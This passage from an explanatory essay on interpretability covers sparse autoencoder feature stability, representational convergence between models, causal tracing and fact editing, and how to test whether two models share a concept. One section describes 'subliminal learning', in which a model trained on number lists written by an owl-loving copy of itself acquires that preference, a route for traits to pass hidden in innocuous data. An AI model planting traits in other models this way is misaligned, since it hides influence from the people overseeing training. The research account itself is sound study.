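This procedure doesn't always find the same features in the same model, which limits its use for comparing concepts. Paulo and Belrose tested this by training autoencoders on the same text in the same order, varying only the autoencoders' random seeds. They counted a feature as shared if it had a counterpart pointing in a similar direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means identical). Two autoencoders shared 42% of their features when trained on Pythia, a small language model, and 30% when trained on Llama 3 8B, a larger one. With nine autoencoders trained on the small model, about 35% of the features in each one appeared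 in none of the others. Some of these unshared features were easy to interpret, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

In each comparison, the autoencoders were trained on the same language model, so the differences come from the autoencoders and not from different concepts in the model. If autoencoders trained on two different models shared 42% of their features, that wouldn't show that the models had different concepts, because two autoencoders trained on one model can disagree just as much.

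Earlier studies found more agreement. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reports that training was robust across two random seeds. Paulo and Belrose point out that earlier studies with high agreement used shorter lists of features and limited the number of active features differently. They also found more agreement when they used autoencoders of that older kind.

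Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) also report a more hopeful result in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on the language model GPT-2, and a feature had, on average, about a 75% chance of reappearing in another autoencoder. Most features reappeared either almost every time or almost never. The 75% isn't directly comparable with 42% or 30%, because the models and the rules for matching features were different.

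The researchers then found that removing stable features harmed the model's next-word predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features were more often about surface details, such as a particular string of letters. They also tended to lie in the same region of activity in every autoencoder, even though their individual directions differed, much as two people could describe positions on the same map with different axes, one using north and east and the other north-east and north-west.

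The number of features an autoencoder can learn also affects which features it finds. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether autoencoders find a unique and complete set of features that can't be divided further. When they added features from larger autoencoders to smaller ones, some improved the reconstruction, so the smaller autoencoders had missed some information.

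They then trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of the first, and found that many features could be divided. One for Albert Einstein split into features for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words that start with a capital E, among others. The penalty for activating many features at once encourages such combinations. If a model represents three colours and three shapes, a small autoencoder might learn six features and activate two for a blue square, while a larger one might learn nine, one for each combination, and activate only one.

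If an autoencoder finds a feature for blue squares in one model and separate features for blue and for square in another, the models may still represent blue squares in the same way. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether a model has one correct set of features, and suggest choosing the number of features to suit the task.

### Evidence that networks converge

Separately trained networks may still have a lot in common, even if no method divides up their activity in a unique way. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that as networks improve, they represent the world in increasingly similar ways, even if some learn from pictures and others from text. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's theory that a single reality lies behind appearances. Their reasoning is that pictures and text both come from the same world.

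Huh's team mainly measured whether networks agree about which things are similar. Take a collection of pictures with captions. For each caption, find the ten others that a language model represents most similarly, and for its picture, find the ten others that a vision model represents most similarly. The score is the proportion of these neighbours that match. If the two models are unrelated, and we compare *k* neighbours among *n* items, the expected score is

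*k / (n − 1)*

or about 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,000 items. The best scores that Huh's team found between language and vision models were about 0.16, so the models agreed far more than chance would predict but still disagreed about most neighbours.

Gröger and colleagues retested the hypothesis with a correction for network width and depth. They repeatedly shuffled the items in one network, so that they no longer matched those in the other, and recalculated the similarity score. They counted a real score as evidence of similarity only if it exceeded nearly all the shuffled ones. If researchers had picked the best-matching layers, they repeated that choice for every shuffle. After this correction, the trend towards convergence largely disappeared for measures such as CKA, which compare the whole geometry. Agreement on which items were neighbours remained, but not agreement on the distances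 to them. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) also reports that better performance is linked to greater similarity only when similarity is measured by shared neighbours.

Two networks might therefore both represent wolves and foxes as among the things most similar to dogs, but differ in how similar to dogs they represent them as being, or in how they relate dogs to hammers. This is less than a shared geometry, though it is still striking when one network was trained only on pictures and the other only on text.

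Translation between embedding spaces is separate evidence of convergence. An embedding is the list of numbers a model uses to represent a piece of text. In 2025 Rishi Jha and colleagues trained a translator to turn one model's embeddings into another's, without giving it any pairs of embeddings of the same text. The translated embeddings had cosine similarities of up to 0.92 with the correct ones. Since the translator had no matching pairs, it could rely only on the overall shape of each model's set of embeddings, so the two shapes must have corresponded quite closely.

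*A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) points out that most recent methods for aligning representations implicitly assume that all the data come from one underlying space. The translator's success supports this assumption for the models it worked on. It doesn't contradict Gröger's results, because a flexible translator can stretch distances and still find the right match. But language models train on much the same internet text, which could make their embeddings similar. Translating whole passages also doesn't show that each concept in one model has a counterpart in the other.

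Even perfect agreement about similarity might not show that two networks have learned the same concept. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that measures of how activity varies together can't solve what philosophers call the disjunction problem. Suppose a unit responds to dogs, and also to foxes in poor light. It might represent dogs and sometimes make mistakes, or it might represent dogs-or-dimly-lit-foxes and always be right. A second network with the same responses would get a high similarity score either way. The paper recommends studying how networks use their representations in tasks, which could help distinguish errors from correct responses.

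### Where a fact appears and where to change it

Researchers study how a network uses information by changing part of the network and observing what happens. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues developed a method called causal tracing to find where language models store facts. A model might complete "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris". The researchers add noise to the words "Eiffel Tower" so that the model no longer gives this answer. They then restore the original activity in one place at a time to see where this brings back "Paris". Restoring activity in the middle layers often worked best, so Meng's team edited the weights there to change the model's answers about a fact.

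In 2023 Peter Hase and colleagues tested whether causal tracing identifies the best layer in which to edit a fact. The choice of layer affected whether an edit succeeded, but the tracing results were almost no help in choosing one. Edits often worked in layers where tracing had not located the fact. This makes sense if tracing finds where information about the fact passes through the network, since changing weights elsewhere can still alter the answer. So if tracing locates a fact in layer 6 of one network and layer 15 of another, the two networks may still represent it in the same way, and editing the same layer may work in both.

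### Traits that pass only between related networks

A network's starting weights can also affect what it learns from another network. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues instructed a language model to love owls and had it write lists containing only numbers. They then trained a copy of the original model on these lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. This effect, which the researchers call subliminal learning, generally did not occur if the two models had started from different weights.

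A simplified calculation shows why the starting point matters. Suppose that a teacher network differs from its starting weights by a small change, *Δ*. For a given input, let *g* be the list of numbers that gives how much each weight affects the output. The teacher's output has then changed by about *g · Δ*, the sum of each weight's change multiplied by its effect. A student with the same starting weights learns to copy this output, and its first step is

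*step = η(g · Δ)g*

where *η* is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. To see whether this moves the student towards the teacher, we multiply the step by the teacher's change:

*step · Δ = η(g · Δ)²*

This can't be negative, so the student moves towards the teacher or not at all, whatever the input is about. If the student starts from different weights, its *g* will differ, and copying the same output could move it in any direction.

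The student acquired its owl preference through training, so the preference isn't innate. But the case shows that networks with the same starting weights don't provide independent evidence. Two models that began as copies of one original may share a feature because both kept it from the original, or because one passed it on to the other.

### What it takes to identify a shared concept

Suppose a researcher finds a feature that responds to dogs in each of two language models and wants to show that both models have the concept DOG. She could strengthen each feature and check that the model becomes more likely to mention barking or leads. She could also remove it and check that the model gets worse at answering questions about dogs but not about cats. For comparison, she should make changes of the same size in random directions. If both features pass these tests, they have similar effects on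 the models' output as well as responding to similar text.

New inputs can help with the disjunction problem. The researcher could test both features on inputs about wolves, foxes and toy dogs, the word for "dog" in another language, and a story that mentions only "the animal that barked at the postman". If one feature responds to the story and the other responds only to the word "dog", the features are different even if they matched on all the original text. The models might still share the concept, because the second model may represent it with another feature.

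She would then need to repeat the work with other autoencoders and with a method that doesn't use autoencoders, in case the match depends on one random seed or one list length. To find out whether models tend to learn the concept independently, she would also need models that started from different random weights. She should compare all the matches with results from shuffled data, and with how closely two autoencoders match when trained on the same model.

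Modular addition is much easier to study than the concept DOG, because researchers can test a network on all 3,481 sums. Even so, they disagree about whether the clock and pizza algorithms are the same method. Nobody can list every situation in which DOG might matter, so two features that have matched on every test so far could still differ on the next one.
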